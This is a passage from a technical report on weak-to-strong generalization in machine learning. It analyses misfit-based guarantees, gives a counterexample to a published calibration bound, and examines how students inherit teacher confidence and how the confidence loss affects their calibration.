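|---|---|---|---|
| KL(student ‖ teacher) | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| KL(teacher ‖ student) | 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

The misfit in each row is the divergence that training minimised. The student from ordinary training is much better than its teacher, but it improves by less than the misfit, so the guarantee fails. Reverse KL is not better in general, because ordinary training would have found the true probability exactly if it had been 0.7. For a related regression problem, Yao and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ordinary direction of KL too, but it requires an extra condition that they acknowledge does not always hold.

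Convexity is also a problem for classifiers. A typical last layer adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The average of two such curves can have two steps with a plateau between them, which no single curve has, so the class is not convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k last layers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. They averaged 100 layers in experiments with GPT-2 models on four text datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, mainly because even students trained on true labels could not represent the truth. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student can represent, gain and misfit were much closer.

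The theorem guarantees no gain if the student can represent its teacher exactly, because the closest function to the teacher is then the teacher itself and the misfit is zero. This fits the linear experiment of Burns and colleagues, in which the student could reproduce every teacher and hardly improved on them. A large language model may be close to this case when all its parameters are trained. If so, its gains must come from limited data, early stopping or the way training searches for a solution, none of which the theorem covers.

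### Averages over many teachers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither a convex class nor one that contains the truth. They treat teacher and student as random, since both depend on which data they happened to see, and prove a result about averages over many such pairs:

average student's error ≤ average teacher's error − average misfit + residual

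Their residual has an explicit formula. It depends on the "posterior mean teacher", the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to a given student, weighted by how likely each one is. If the student's predictions match that average, the residual is zero. For squared error, the average is an ordinary mean and the residual is

2 × √(student's error) × √(squared distance from student to posterior mean teacher)

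The proof begins with the same triangle as before. The squared distance from teacher to truth equals the squared distance from teacher to student, plus the squared distance from student to truth, plus a term that depends on the angle at the student. If we hold the student fixed and average over its possible teachers, this last term depends on the teachers only through their mean. It is zero when the student equals that mean, and the formula above bounds it otherwise.

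Suppose the right answer is 1 and two equally likely teachers predict 0.5 and 1.1. Both lead to the same student, which predicts their mean, 0.8. The teachers' squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average. The average misfit is 0.09 and the student's squared error is 0.04, which equals 0.13 − 0.09. Averaging removes the part of the error that varies between teachers and leaves the part they share, which is there because their mean is 0.2 too low. The guarantee holds only on average over teachers, and in this example the student's error is larger than the better teacher's, 0.04 compared with 0.01.

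The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain if every teacher leads to a different student. Each student then has only one possible teacher, so the posterior mean is that teacher. The formula reduces to the ordinary triangle inequality, which allows the student to be worse than its teacher. The theorem guarantees a gain only if training discards enough information about the individual teacher.

Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one example with linear teachers. The student is a much larger model, but it has fewer weak labels than the teacher has parameters. As the models grow, the residual vanishes and the misfit approaches B(1 − r), where B is the variance of the teachers' weights and r is the number of labels per teacher parameter. With B = 1 and r = 0.25, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by 0.75. The example is rather artificial, because the part of the predictions that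 the teachers share shrinks to nothing as the models grow, leaving only their random differences. The improvement comes entirely from learning less of a very noisy teacher, so a student that always predicted zero would gain the full 1.0.

### Why disagreement both limits and predicts the gain

Disagreement between student and teacher limits how far the student can move under Theorem 1 and guarantees a gain under the misfit theorem. The two results are compatible because Theorem 1 applies to any student, while the misfit theorem applies only to a student that is the closest point to its teacher in a suitable class.

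Suppose the teacher's error is 1 and the misfit between student and teacher is 0.25, both measured as squared error. The student is then 0.5 away from the teacher, but it could be in any direction.

| Direction from teacher to student | Student's error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the truth | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Right angle at the student | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Straight away from the truth | 2.25 | +1.25 |

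The amount of disagreement alone is consistent with all three cases. The assumptions of the misfit theorem rule out the last one and any other case worse than the right angle. The gain is then at least the misfit and at most about twice its square root. With a misfit of 0.01, the gain is between 0.01 and 0.19. When the misfit is small, its square root is much larger than the misfit, so the upper limit is many times the lower one.

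The misfit theorem therefore gives no reason to make student and teacher disagree on purpose. If training stops early, the student may disagree more with its teacher, but it is no longer the closest point in its class to the teacher, so the guarantee no longer applies. The useful disagreement remains after the student has fitted the teacher as well as its class allows. Yao and colleagues are right that perfect imitation rules out any gain, but a student that cannot reproduce its teacher's mistakes will not imitate it perfectly, even when trained to minimise disagreement.

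### A counterexample for calibration

Theorem 2 of Yao and colleagues limits the change in marginal calibration error (MCE):

|student's MCE − teacher's MCE| ≤ 2 × √(1 − exp(−D))

If D is small, the student's calibration should therefore be close to the teacher's. The test below is an original, unpublished calculation. Its two models come from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022), which uses them to show that calibration error can jump.

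In a simple example, two inputs are equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. The teacher cannot tell them apart and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both. The student gives it 0.51 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", first input | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Probability of "yes", second input | 0.5 | 0.49 |
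| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| MCE | 0 | 0.98 |

The teacher is perfectly calibrated, because "yes" is right half of the time when its probability is 0.5. When the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.51, "yes" is always right, which is a difference of 0.49. The same difference occurs for "no", and again on the other input, so the student's MCE is 0.98. The disagreement is

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.51) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.49) ≈ 0.0002

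and the theorem limits the change in MCE to about 0.03. The actual change is more than 30 times that, so the theorem is false as stated. Moving the student's probabilities closer to 0.5 only makes this worse. D then approaches zero while the MCE approaches 1, so even a student that becomes almost identical to its teacher need not inherit its calibration.

The expected calibration error (ECE) on the top answer also rises, from zero for the teacher to 0.49 for the student, because the student is always right but has a confidence of 0.51. Binning does not change this, since both answers have the same confidence.

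The example also shows that a small KL divergence does not limit accuracy, which rises here from chance to 100%. If the student had leaned the other way on both inputs, its accuracy would have been zero with the same KL divergence. Theorem 1 still holds because it concerns a different kind of error, which falls only from 0.693 to 0.673, just within the 0.0204 that the short proof allows.

A small average disagreement D does limit how much the student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's on questions where the teacher is confident. If the teacher is 95% confident and the student chooses the other answer, the divergence on that question is at least 0.49. When D is 0.01, this can happen on at most about 2% of all questions. Accuracy can therefore change a lot at a small D only if the teacher's confidence is near 0.5 on many questions.

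### The missing assumption

The error is in the first step of the proof, where Yao and colleagues replace the MCE with the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities for each input. The MCE instead compares the model's probabilities with how often each class is right among all inputs that receive the same prediction. The teacher in the counterexample gives both inputs the same prediction, so its mistakes cancel in the MCE but not in the distance from the truth. That distance changes only from 1.00 to 0.98, well within the limit. It can be larger than the MCE but never smaller. The later steps are sound, so the proof establishes a theorem about closeness to the truth, not about calibration.

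The proof does work for two classes if we also assume that the student's probability is a one-to-one function of the teacher's. For example, the student might always give 0.7 where the teacher gives 0.6, and never give 0.7 anywhere else. Grouping inputs by their predicted probability then produces the same groups for both models, so the true frequency of each class within a group is also the same. Replacing the teacher's probability with the student's can change the distance to that frequency by at most the difference between the two probabilities. Averaging over inputs and adding up the two classes gives a limit of twice the average difference, which the remaining steps show is at most 2 × √(1 − exp(−D)).

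Such a student only maps each value of the teacher's confidence to a new value. It can become more accurate by moving all the inputs that share a teacher confidence across 0.5, but it cannot distinguish between those inputs. This excludes much of what makes weak-to-strong generalization interesting, because a student with a better representation should be able to separate inputs that its teacher cannot.

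The assumption may hold trivially, because a neural network's outputs have many decimal places and so teacher and student may each give a different probability to every input. Each group then contains a single input, and the student's probability is a one-to-one function of the teacher's. This does not help, because the MCE is then just the distance between the predictions and the truth. If every question has one certain answer, a model that is right on 90% of its answers at a confidence of about 0.9 would have a large MCE, even though it would normally be called well calibrated. Experiments avoid this problem by putting similar predictions into bins, but the theorem does not cover binned errors.

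The students in the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments approached their teachers' ECE with longer training. This is plausible even without the theorem. If a teacher's probabilities are spread out, few of them lie close to 0.5 or to the edge of a bin, so small differences between the models rarely move an answer across one of these boundaries. But the explanation of the U-shaped curves as a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and the disagreement between student and teacher no longer has theoretical support.

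### Measures without jumps

The jump is a known weakness of ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the same two-point example and ask whether a large ECE matters if a tiny change to the predictions would remove it. In their example, standard binning of the probability of "yes" gives an ECE of either zero or almost 0.5, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

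Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring a model's distance from calibration, the smallest average change to its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. The student in the counterexample is at a distance of 0.01, because it would be calibrated if it gave 0.5 for both inputs. If two models' probabilities differ by 0.01 on average, their distances from calibration differ by at most 0.01.

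One usually cannot calculate this distance exactly from predictions and labels alone, but the smooth calibration error is a practical substitute. Let p be the predicted probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 otherwise. One multiplies y − p by a weight that depends on p and takes the average. The smooth calibration error is the largest absolute value this average can reach using a weight function whose value and slope both stay between −1 and 1. Without the limit on the slope, the result would be the ECE for the probability of "yes". The weight could then jump from −1 at 0.49 to +1 at 0.51, giving the student an error of 0.49. With the limit, these two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so the error is 0.0049.

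Gopalan and Hu prove that the smooth calibration error changes by at most twice the average difference between two models' probabilities. The sound steps in the proof of Yao and colleagues limit that difference to √(1 − exp(−D)). Together, the two results repair Theorem 2 for two classes. The limit stays exactly the same, and only the measure of calibration changes:

|student's smooth error − teacher's smooth error| ≤ 2 × √(1 − exp(−D))

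The limit on the distance from calibration is half as large. A student that closely copies a well-calibrated teacher is therefore close to calibrated by this measure, whatever its ECE.

Błasiok and colleagues show that a binned error is an upper limit on the distance from calibration only after the bin width is added. With ten bins of width 0.1, a measured error of 0.05 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.15. But ECE is not wrong, and the smooth measures can hide something that users care about. Suppose a user can bet on "yes", bet on "no", or take a guaranteed payment of 0.6, where a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing. If they trust the student's stated confidence of 0.51, they take the 0.6 every time. If they knew that the student was always right, they would bet on its answer and get 1. With the teacher, they could do no better than 0.6. The student's high ECE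 reflects this missed gain, which arises because the student has learned which answer is right but its confidence has hardly changed.

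## Why can a student gain accuracy and lose calibration?

In the betting example, the student had learned which answer was right, but its confidence had hardly changed. A milder version of this may explain why larger students had higher ECE in the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments. A large student would become more accurate than its teacher but keep roughly the same confidence, so it would not be sure enough of its answers. Yao and colleagues instead cite the finding of Guo and colleagues (2017) that larger networks tend to be worse calibrated. The networks in that study were overconfident, so this explanation implies that a large student is too sure of its answers. Its confidence would then need to be lowered, whereas under the first explanation it would need to be raised.

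### The gap between confidence and accuracy

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy. To prove this, write the definition of ECE as a formula:

ECE = sum over bins of share × |confidence − accuracy|

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Moving the absolute value outside the sum can therefore only make the result smaller:

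ECE ≥ |sum over bins of share × (confidence − accuracy)| = |mean confidence − overall accuracy|

If a student has a mean confidence of 0.80 and answers 88% of questions correctly, its ECE is at least 0.08, regardless of the number of bins. The ECE is exactly 0.08 if no bin is overconfident.

*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) splits ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The first adds up the errors in bins where confidence is higher than accuracy, and the second does the same for bins where it is lower. Subtracting the second from the first gives mean confidence minus accuracy, which we can call the signed error. It is positive for a model that is overconfident on average and negative for one that is underconfident.

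The signed error also shows how a gain in accuracy affects calibration:

student's signed error = teacher's signed error − accuracy gain + change in mean confidence

This follows from the definition, but applying it to weak-to-strong training is this report's own calculation, which no study has tested. The invented figures below show three teachers whose students each gain eight points of accuracy and keep their teacher's mean confidence.

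| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Mean confidence of both | Student's accuracy | Teacher's signed error | Student's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 80% | 88% | 0 | −8 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 88% | 88% | +8 points | 0 |
| Underconfident | 80% | 76% | 88% | −4 points | −12 points |

The same gain in accuracy makes the student of a calibrated or underconfident teacher worse calibrated than the teacher, but corrects an overconfident teacher's calibration error. Burns and colleagues say their weak labels were "typically well-calibrated", so the first row is the most relevant to their experiments. They mention this while discussing whether to discard low-confidence labels, but give no figures for it and do not report their students' calibration.

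### Overconfidence in large networks

Overconfidence comes from training on labels that give the right answer a probability of 1. As Kim and colleagues explain, the cross-entropy loss on such labels never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the score of the top answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. Its accuracy on new examples may hardly change, so its confidence comes to exceed its accuracy. A larger network can fit the training examples more completely, so its confidence can rise further.

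*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) still treats it as established that accurate networks are normally overconfident. The link between overconfidence and model size is less certain. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found a weaker link in more recent image models, and *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) notes that pretraining can improve calibration on language tasks.

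For current language models, the kind of training seems to matter a great deal. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a base model is less accurate but better calibrated than the same model after post-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two versions are the same size, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

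The students in the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments are base models, and their main training is one pass over soft labels. Neither condition favours the kind of overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described. Soft labels penalise a student for being more confident than its teacher, and a single pass gives it little chance to memorise individual examples.

A student could still become overconfident by copying its teacher, which learns from true labels. If larger teachers are more overconfident, their soft labels will be too, and a student that copies those labels will inherit the overconfidence. The student's own size would then not be the cause.

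### How soft and hard labels set the student's confidence

It seems natural that a student trained on soft labels should end up as confident as its teacher. This is only approximately true, even with unlimited data. Suppose a student is perfectly calibrated to its labels: whenever it gives an answer with confidence 0.8, the labels assign that answer a probability of 0.8 on average. Then

student's mean confidence = average probability that the labels give to the student's answer

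This probability is the teacher's confidence when the student and teacher agree. When they disagree on a two-class question, it is one minus the teacher's confidence, which is lower. Every disagreement therefore lowers the student's average confidence, which can at most equal the teacher's.

How much this matters depends on which answers the student changes. Suppose the teacher's mean confidence is 0.80, and the student disagrees with it on 10% of questions. On those questions, the teacher's confidence averages 0.60, so its label gives the student's answer an average of 0.40. This lowers the student's mean confidence to 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.78. If the student's accuracy is 88%, its ECE is at least 0.10, compared with at least 0.08 if its mean confidence had stayed at 0.80.

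Correcting confident mistakes costs more. In the earlier example of ten equivalent negative film reviews, suppose the teacher gave its eight correct and two wrong labels with confidence 0.9 each time. A student that gives all ten the same prediction will settle on the average label for "negative":

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The teacher is right on 80% of the ten reviews with confidence 0.90, so it is overconfident by 10 points. The student is right on all ten with confidence 0.74, so it is underconfident by 26 points. The averaging that removed the teacher's mistakes also lowered the student's confidence.

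Hard labels, by contrast, record only the teacher's answer, so the average probability they give the student's answer is the rate at which student and teacher agree. A student calibrated to hard labels has an average confidence equal to that rate. It is therefore overconfident if it agrees with its teacher more often than it is right, and underconfident if it agrees less often than it is right.

The two invented students from the earlier discussion of agreement illustrate both cases. Their teacher is right on 70% of questions, and we now assume its confidence is always 0.7, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

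| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with teacher | Mean confidence, hard labels | Mean confidence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 78.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| Larger | 83.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 62.0% |

With hard labels, the smaller student is overconfident by 6 points and the larger one is underconfident by 3. With soft labels, both are underconfident, the smaller by about 15 points and the larger by about 21. The soft-label errors are large because this teacher is equally confident on every question, so the student loses 40 points of confidence wherever it disagrees with the teacher. A teacher less confident in its wrong answers would produce a smaller error.

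Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, and in a handful of settings this pushed agreement with the teacher below the student's accuracy. They single out these cases, which suggests that after plain fine-tuning, real students usually agree with their teacher more often than they are correct. If so, training such students on hard labels would tend to make them overconfident.

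Busbridge and colleagues checked calibration in language models that learned to predict text from a teacher. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were calibrated to those tokens, while students trained on the full distribution were not. The averages above would lead us to expect this. But a student calibrated to its teacher's labels is not necessarily calibrated to the truth.

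Hard labels also discard information. Busbridge and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the student was trained on only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. Its loss on real text was 0.11 higher than with the full distribution. This loss depends on the student's probabilities as well as its top answer, so the result does not show how much of the increase came from worse calibration.

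The averages are based on the assumption that the student is calibrated to the teacher's labels on new questions too. But a student trained with many passes over a small dataset may memorise the labels instead. If it has memorised hard labels, its confidence can be near 1 on new questions even if it agrees with its teacher on only 80% of them. It is then overconfident about matching the weak labels, as Guo and colleagues found networks to be about matching true ones.

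### What students take over from stronger teachers

Distillation studies provide the best evidence on whether students inherit confidence, although their teachers are usually more accurate than their students. Kim and colleagues lowered a teacher's confidence without changing any of its answers. They used temperature scaling, dividing the teacher's scores by 1.5 before converting them into probabilities. They then trained smaller students on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

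Kim and colleagues report accuracy and both parts of the ECE, from which one can calculate each model's mean confidence.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's mean confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1, unscaled | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1, scaled | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
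| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2, unscaled | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2, scaled | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |

Each student's mean confidence is within about three points of its teacher's. When scaling lowered the teachers' confidence by nine or ten points, the students' fell by about eight. The overconfident part of the students' ECE dropped from 0.169 to 0.085 in the first pair and from 0.111 to 0.029 in the second. Because scaling did not change the teachers' answers, this is good evidence that the teacher's confidence causes the student's. The students also learned from true labels, which had a weight of 10% in the loss and may explain why the first student remained more confident than its scaled teacher.

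Kim and colleagues conclude more broadly that a teacher's calibration error determines how well its student learns. Across 17 teachers, calibration error explained 92% of the variation in student accuracy for one student architecture and 90% for another, while the teachers' accuracy explained only 68% and 56%. However, the teachers also differed in design, so the correlation alone does not show that calibration was the cause.

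The scaling experiment does not entirely support that conclusion either. In the first pair, scaling raised the teacher's calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131 on the measure Kim and colleagues prefer, which covers the probabilities of all classes, but the student still became more accurate and better calibrated. The teacher's lower confidence appears to have helped. Kim and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher balances the true labels, which always have a probability of 1.

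The signed error suggests that the accuracy gap between teacher and student is a further reason. The first student is almost seven points less accurate than its teacher, so confidence that suits the teacher is too high for the student. Making the teacher slightly underconfident compensates for this. In weak-to-strong training the student is the more accurate model, so the same change would make its calibration worse. The best teacher for the student's calibration would be slightly overconfident, by about as much as the student will exceed it in accuracy. If softer labels also improve accuracy in weak-to-strong training, as they did here, then making the teacher less confident would improve the student's accuracy but worsen its calibration.

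Other studies found that students inherit calibration less exactly. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on large models' predictions for 153 tabular datasets. Students built from decision trees had an ECE within about 0.01 of their teacher's, on average, while small neural networks were worse calibrated by 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not report a full table of ECE values or the direction of the errors.

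Inherited confidence would also be misleading if the teacher labelled examples whose answers it had already been given. The teachers in Tanna and colleagues' work take the labelled training examples as input along with each new question. When a teacher labelled those same training examples, it typically gave the true class a probability above 99.9%. On unseen examples from a five-class dataset, it typically spread a meaningful share of the probability over two or three classes.

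Calibration can also depend on how closely the inputs resemble the training data. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) trained a student image classifier on the average predictions of an ensemble of networks. The student's probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's on images like the training data, but its uncertainty estimates were significantly worse on unfamiliar images. Inherited confidence may therefore be unreliable when a more capable student answers questions unlike those its teacher labelled.

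### A student more accurate than its teacher

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) come closer to the weak-to-strong case because some of their students beat their teachers. They trained a small image classifier, MobileNet, with each of four teachers. The student learned from blends of two photographs (a technique called mixup), and the teacher labelled each blend. On CIFAR-100, the students with a teacher learned only from its predictions, not from true labels.

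| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's mean confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's mean confidence | ECE, teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2% | 91.9% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 88.8% | 0.017 to 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6% | 88.7% | 84.1% | 88.9% | 0.062 to 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0% | 79.1% | 81.1% | 77.5% | 0.029 to 0.036 |

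The ResNet student became 1.5 points more accurate than its teacher and kept almost exactly the same confidence. Its ECE fell because the teacher was overconfident, as in the second row of the invented example. Without mixup, the student's accuracy was 82.0%, slightly below the teacher's, so the gain came from mixup and not from a better pretrained representation.

ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident by about 3 points, and its student by almost 4. The same student network trained on true labels without a teacher had nearly the same accuracy (81.1%) but was much more confident. Medina and colleagues report its mean confidence as 95.3% in one comparison and 91.2% in another, where they say it was trained with mixup. Both figures are at least 13 points higher than the mean confidence of ConvNeXt-Tiny's student. The labels can explain this difference, but network size cannot, because both versions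 use the same network. ConvNeXt-Tiny's student was underconfident even without mixup, with an accuracy of 79.6% and a mean confidence of 76.6%.

Medina and colleagues also raised the distillation temperature from 2 to 10, which softens the teacher and student predictions being compared. With the overconfident ViT teacher, the student's ECE fell from 0.032 to 0.016. With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the teacher, the student's ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.067 as its mean confidence dropped from 77.5% to 73.1%, although they describe the fall in ECE as consistent across all four teachers. Lowering confidence improves calibration when a student is overconfident but worsens it when the student is already underconfident, so one has to know which is the case first.

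ImageNet provides the clearest case of a student that gained accuracy and lost calibration. The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny was right on 69.5% of images, compared with 65.9% for its teacher, but its ECE was higher, at 0.194 compared with 0.152. The student's mean confidence was 75.7%, compared with the teacher's 70.3%. This gap was larger than the gap in accuracy, so the student was more overconfident on average. Students therefore don't always keep their teacher's confidence. But this student also learned from true labels, which had a weight of 0.2 in the loss, so its confidence didn't come only from the teacher's predictions.

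Another problem is that the ImageNet figures are inconsistent. Medina and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.1%, a mean confidence of 86.0% and an ECE of 0.127 for the student trained without a teacher. By the inequality above, that ECE must be at least 0.159, so at least one of the three values is wrong. The ImageNet case deserves less weight until someone has checked them. The CIFAR-100 values in the table all satisfy the inequality.

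These image experiments support the idea that a student's confidence depends heavily on its teacher's, but they don't show how closely a larger language model would follow a weaker one. Medina and colleagues' weak teachers are weak only in accuracy, and their student is a compact network without a large pretraining advantage that would let it correct many of its teacher's mistakes. The tasks also have up to 1,000 classes, so the student can spread probability over many wrong answers, whereas with two classes any probability it takes from one answer goes to the other. The inequality and the formula for the signed error apply in every case, but the change in confidence has to be measured.

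### What would settle the question for language models

Yao and colleagues appear to be the only ones who have published direct measurements of student calibration in weak-to-strong training of language models. Kong and colleagues, reviewing related work in 2026, name no other study of it. Yao and colleagues report ECE but not whether the student is overconfident or underconfident, so their curves are compatible with both explanations.

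Inherited confidence can explain why larger students were worse calibrated only if the teacher is underconfident, well calibrated or slightly overconfident. Suppose a student reaches 95% accuracy with Pythia-70M as its teacher and keeps the teacher's mean confidence, which was calculated earlier to be between 87.5% and 97.4%. If that confidence is 87.5%, the student's ECE is at least 0.075. If it is 97.4%, the student's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 2.4 points, half as much as the teacher's does.

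The effect of longer training also gives some support to the idea that students inherit underconfidence from their teachers. Overconfidence usually grows as a network fits its labels more closely, but these students' ECE fell along with their accuracy, which is what would happen if an underconfident student copied more of its teacher's mistakes. The evidence is weak because an overconfident student could produce the same curves, as described earlier.

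Inherited confidence might also explain the left half of the U shape, since a student has less accuracy to gain over a better teacher and so less room to be underconfident. It cannot explain differences between ceiling models, which are fine-tuned on true labels and have no teacher. If larger ceiling models also had a higher ECE, at least part of the effect must come from model size or how far training had progressed.

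Yao and colleagues could distinguish between the explanations using predictions they must already have computed. The most useful plot would show each student's signed error next to its teacher's. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, would also show whether the errors have the same sign at every level of confidence.

| Measurement | If large students are overconfident | If they inherit too little confidence |
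|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Positive | Negative |
| Curve in the reliability diagram | Mostly below the diagonal | Mostly above the diagonal |
| Student's mean confidence | Higher than its accuracy, whatever the teacher's | Close to the teacher's or below it |
| Effect of making the teacher's labels slightly less confident | ECE falls | ECE rises |

The experiment in the last row would require new training runs, but it would test the cause directly. It would use Kim and colleagues' temperature scaling to change a weak teacher's confidence without changing its answers, then train one copy of the same large student on the original labels and another on the rescaled labels. Repeating the experiment with hard labels would show whether the direction of the error depends on agreement, as the calculation above predicts.

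## Which changes to training improve accuracy, and what do they do to calibration?

Most attempts to improve weak-to-strong training change the labels the student is trained to match, or how strictly it must match them. On language tasks, the largest gains in accuracy come from training that favors the student's own answers over its teacher's. This should also make the student more confident, which would improve calibration if it was underconfident and worsen it if it was overconfident. None of the studies of these methods reports the student's calibration, so the effect has to be inferred from the training objectives.

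### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues replaced the weak label with a mixture of two things, the weak label itself and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened student prediction

"Hardened" means rounded to 0 or 1. Because the datasets have equal numbers of both classes, the cut-off is the student's median probability of "yes" in each batch, rather than a fixed 0.5. Half the examples therefore count as 1 and half as 0, which keeps the student from reinforcing a general lean towards one answer. This balancing made little difference for most pairs of models but helped a great deal for a few.

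The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The table shows the target for "yes" on questions where the student leans towards "yes".

| Weak label for "yes" | Target with α = 0.5 | Target with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

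In the third row the teacher answers "no" with confidence 0.7. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3, the teacher's answer, but the mixed target stays above 0.5. The target is above 0.5 even in the last row, where the teacher is almost certain of "no". Once α reaches 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the target is always on the student's side of 0.5, however confident the teacher is. The weak labels can still change an answer after that, because a low target pulls the student's probability down and may move the example into the lower half of its batch.

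The teacher therefore influences the student most at the start of training, when the student has picked up the general task but has had little time to learn the teacher's mistakes. This would explain why the method works best for large students, whose early answers are already good. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student almost reached its ceiling. Smaller students did slightly worse with this method than with plain fine-tuning, perhaps because the loss reinforced their own early mistakes.

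Students trained with the confidence loss also overfitted less to the weak labels. When the gap between teacher and student was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to choose the best point to stop training added about 15 percentage points of PGR under plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

EleutherAI found a much weaker effect with its 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, so the average gain could easily be due to chance. The count of wins looks like stronger evidence, since 16 or more would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the two losses were equally good. The two results probably differ because most of the wins were small and cross-entropy won by more on a few datasets. EleutherAI's finding doesn't contradict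 the original one, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit with a similar gap between teacher and student.

EleutherAI tried two other ways to reward confidence, penalizing uncertain predictions and training only on examples where the student was still unsure, but neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. Burns and colleagues penalized probabilities near 0.5, which helped when they trained only a linear classifier but generally did less well than the mixed target when they fine-tuned the whole model.

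Burns and colleagues also report many changes that brought no improvement, including stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, averaging the model's weights over training, and a loss designed for noisy labels. One of these failures is relevant to the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student corrects its teacher by giving similar inputs the same answer. Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently, but this did not help on the datasets they tried. Large pretrained models may already be consistent enough that the penalty adds nothing. The experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they are weak evidence against any single method.

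### How the confidence loss should affect calibration

A student that matches its targets on average will have a mean confidence of

α + (1 − α) × w

where w is the average probability that the weak labels give to the student's answers. Under plain fine-tuning α is zero and the mean confidence is simply w.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated teacher answers every question with confidence 0.6 and is right on 60% of them, and the ceiling accuracy is 90%. A student with a PGR of 0.25 has an accuracy of 67.5%, and one with a PGR of 0.8 has an accuracy of 84%. We also assume that the student agrees with its teacher on at least half of the questions, so w is between 0.5 and 0.6.

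| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.5% | 50% to 60% | underconfident by 7.5 to 17.5 points |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 84% | 87.5% to 90% | overconfident by 3.5 to 6 points |

Based on these figures, the confidence loss would improve calibration on average, because the student started out underconfident and the loss raises its confidence more than its accuracy. If a student were already well calibrated or overconfident, its calibration would get worse unless its accuracy rose enough to compensate.

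The student also learns to be fairly confident even when it is guessing, which the average doesn't show. With α = 0.75, the target for the answer the student leans towards is 0.875 when the teacher is undecided at 0.5, and it never falls below 0.75 whatever the teacher's confidence. Someone who wanted to check the student's least certain answers by hand would therefore find few marked as uncertain.

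Nobody appears to have checked these predictions. Burns and colleagues report accuracy and agreement with the teacher. EleutherAI reports ROC AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks its examples, so doubling every logit would make the model more confident without changing its ROC AUC.

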